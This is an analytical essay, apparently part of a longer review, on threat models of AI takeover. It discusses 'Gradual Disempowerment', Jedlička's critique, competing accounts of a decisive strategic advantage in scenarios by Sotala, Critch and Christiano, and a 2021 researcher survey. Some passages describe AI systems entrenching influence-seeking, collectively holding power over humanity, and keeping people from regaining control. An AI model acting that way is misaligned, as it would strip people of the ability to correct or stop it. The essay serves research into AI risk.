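In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain what people could lose even though nobody is in charge today. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

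In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century. If AI replaces human labour, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. Companies will adopt AI because their competitors do. People may also stop training for a job long before AI can do it, which makes it more likely that AI will be needed to do it. The warning signs could also be misleading, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

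Governments might change in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. AI forces could remove this limit on a government's power, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it started.

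Culture is a less familiar case. Harmful ideologies have spread many times, but the damage they could do was limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing ended up in the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

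A healthy institution may not be able to correct an unhealthy one. For example, the state could tax AI companies and share the money out, which would solve an economic problem. But everyone would then rely more heavily on good government, and the state would have less reason to govern well because it would no longer depend on its citizens.

Most of the actors here are people. Managers buy software that saves money, officials automate their departments to keep up with rival states, and lonely people choose AI companions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of control requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI and could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it. A user may be satisfied with an AI system that contributes slightly to everyone's loss of influence,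 including the user's own.

The paper doesn't identify a point of no return, and it lists the search for such thresholds among the open research questions. It distinguishes *relative* disempowerment, where people live comfortably but have less and less influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, where people may struggle to get food or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. People who can't afford food are in no position to reverse their disempowerment. By that stage, the AI systems together might well be able to disempower humans on purpose, but humans would already have lost most of what the systems could take.

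The proposed remedies include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more there is to gain by getting around it.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that this account portrays people as far too passive. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in real societies people also react to changes that hurt them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have gone on strike over AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines society splitting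 into a bloc whose income depends on AI and a resistance movement of those who have lost out.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", the phrase Kulveit and colleagues use. AI is likely to spread at different speeds and with different results because the European Union has stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. He adds that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

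*Gradual Disempowerment* had already answered part of this criticism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and unite to stop it, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Countries that held back could fall behind those that didn't, so the strongest economies might end up with the least powerful citizens. Jedlička thinks the paper still treats open conflict only as a side issue.

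His examples make resistance seem likely, but they don't show that it would succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Timing probably matters more than how angry people are. For example, a writers' strike can succeed only while studios still need scripts from humans. Resistance could also turn violent and be the kind of shock that sets off the cascade in the second part of *What failure looks like*.

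The differences between regions are a better reason for hope. Disempowerment would be incomplete if even one large country kept its people in charge and stayed strong. Whether it could stay strong depends on how much it would lose by keeping people involved, which is also the unknown in the dispute between Christiano and Critch.

### Three ways to describe the outcome

In all three accounts, people end up unable to correct or stop what AI systems do. This is separate from whether the systems have a DSA then or had one earlier. Sotala's "gradual takeover" is a useful test case because it ends in much the same way, with AIs making all the decisions, and he labels the AIs' advantage "major".

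We could say that the AIs in Sotala's scenario collectively hold a DSA that none of them uses. If they all turned against people, people would lose, which is roughly what Carlsmith means by a long-term correlation DSA. Shulman's point about robot armies supports this description, and if we accept it, Sotala's label should be "decisive".

AI systems may well hold an advantage over humanity together in the final state, but that doesn't explain how people lost control. If AI systems could never disobey an instruction, they couldn't try to take over, and it would be odd to say they had an advantage over humanity. Managers would still replace workers with them, and governments would still need their citizens less, so most of the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would go ahead unchanged.

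Alternatively, we could say that cases like Sotala's scenario involve neither a decisive nor a major strategic advantage. Something else must then keep people from taking back control. It could be dependence, because people won't switch off the systems that supply their food, even if they could. It could also be competition, if every country would like to slow down but none will go first.

Neither obstacle looks permanent by itself. With a decade to prepare, people could rebuild what they needed to live without the systems, and obedient AI would help them do it. Countries sometimes sign treaties. Someone would also still be instructing the obedient systems, so a few people might hold power while the rest had lost it. A permanent loss of control for nearly everyone probably requires something more, such as the poverty of absolute disempowerment or AI systems that resist.

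Finally, a DSA could appear late, as a result of lost control. This is what Carlsmith's reader had in mind, and it fits the production web well. The companies have no advantage over humanity when they sell their first management software, but they have one by the time people can no longer shut down their factories. A late DSA also fits the two parts of *What failure looks like*. Christiano thinks that if influence-seeking systems become entrenched in the world of the first part, that world could rapidly change into a much worse one, where humans lose control completely. A late DSA also makes sense of the argument about permanence, since people could drift into a position that AI systems then keep them in.

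On this description, Sotala's scenario needs different labels at different stages, because the AIs have no special advantage when people start handing over functions but have a decisive one by the time everybody depends on them. The late-DSA description seems the best of the three for his scenario and for Critch's. It fits *Gradual Disempowerment* less well, because in that paper's scenario people could lose everything that matters to them without the AI systems ever opposing them.

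If the danger is that AI systems together hold an advantage they have not used, the main things to track are their combined strength and their goals. If the danger is that institutions are ceasing to need people, better signs would be the ones Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. If a decisive strategic advantage comes late, those economic figures could give earlier warning, while tests of the AI systems themselves might find nothing wrong.

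### What researchers expected in 2021

In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett reported a survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. Supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause.

| Scenario | Average probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence takes over | 16% |
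| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The slow loss of control in part 1 of Christiano's essay came out slightly ahead of both kinds of takeover, but a two-point gap is too small to mean much. Some answers under "other" also described variations on the first three scenarios. The survey records what one group of specialists thought several years before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. If Shulman was right about how people read the essay, some respondents may have pictured robot armies in part 1 and others a peaceful decline.

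Critch later gave a much more definite forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, and he thought the handover would most likely come between 2030 and 2040. His figure isn't comparable with the survey's, because the respondents were told to assume that a catastrophe had already happened.
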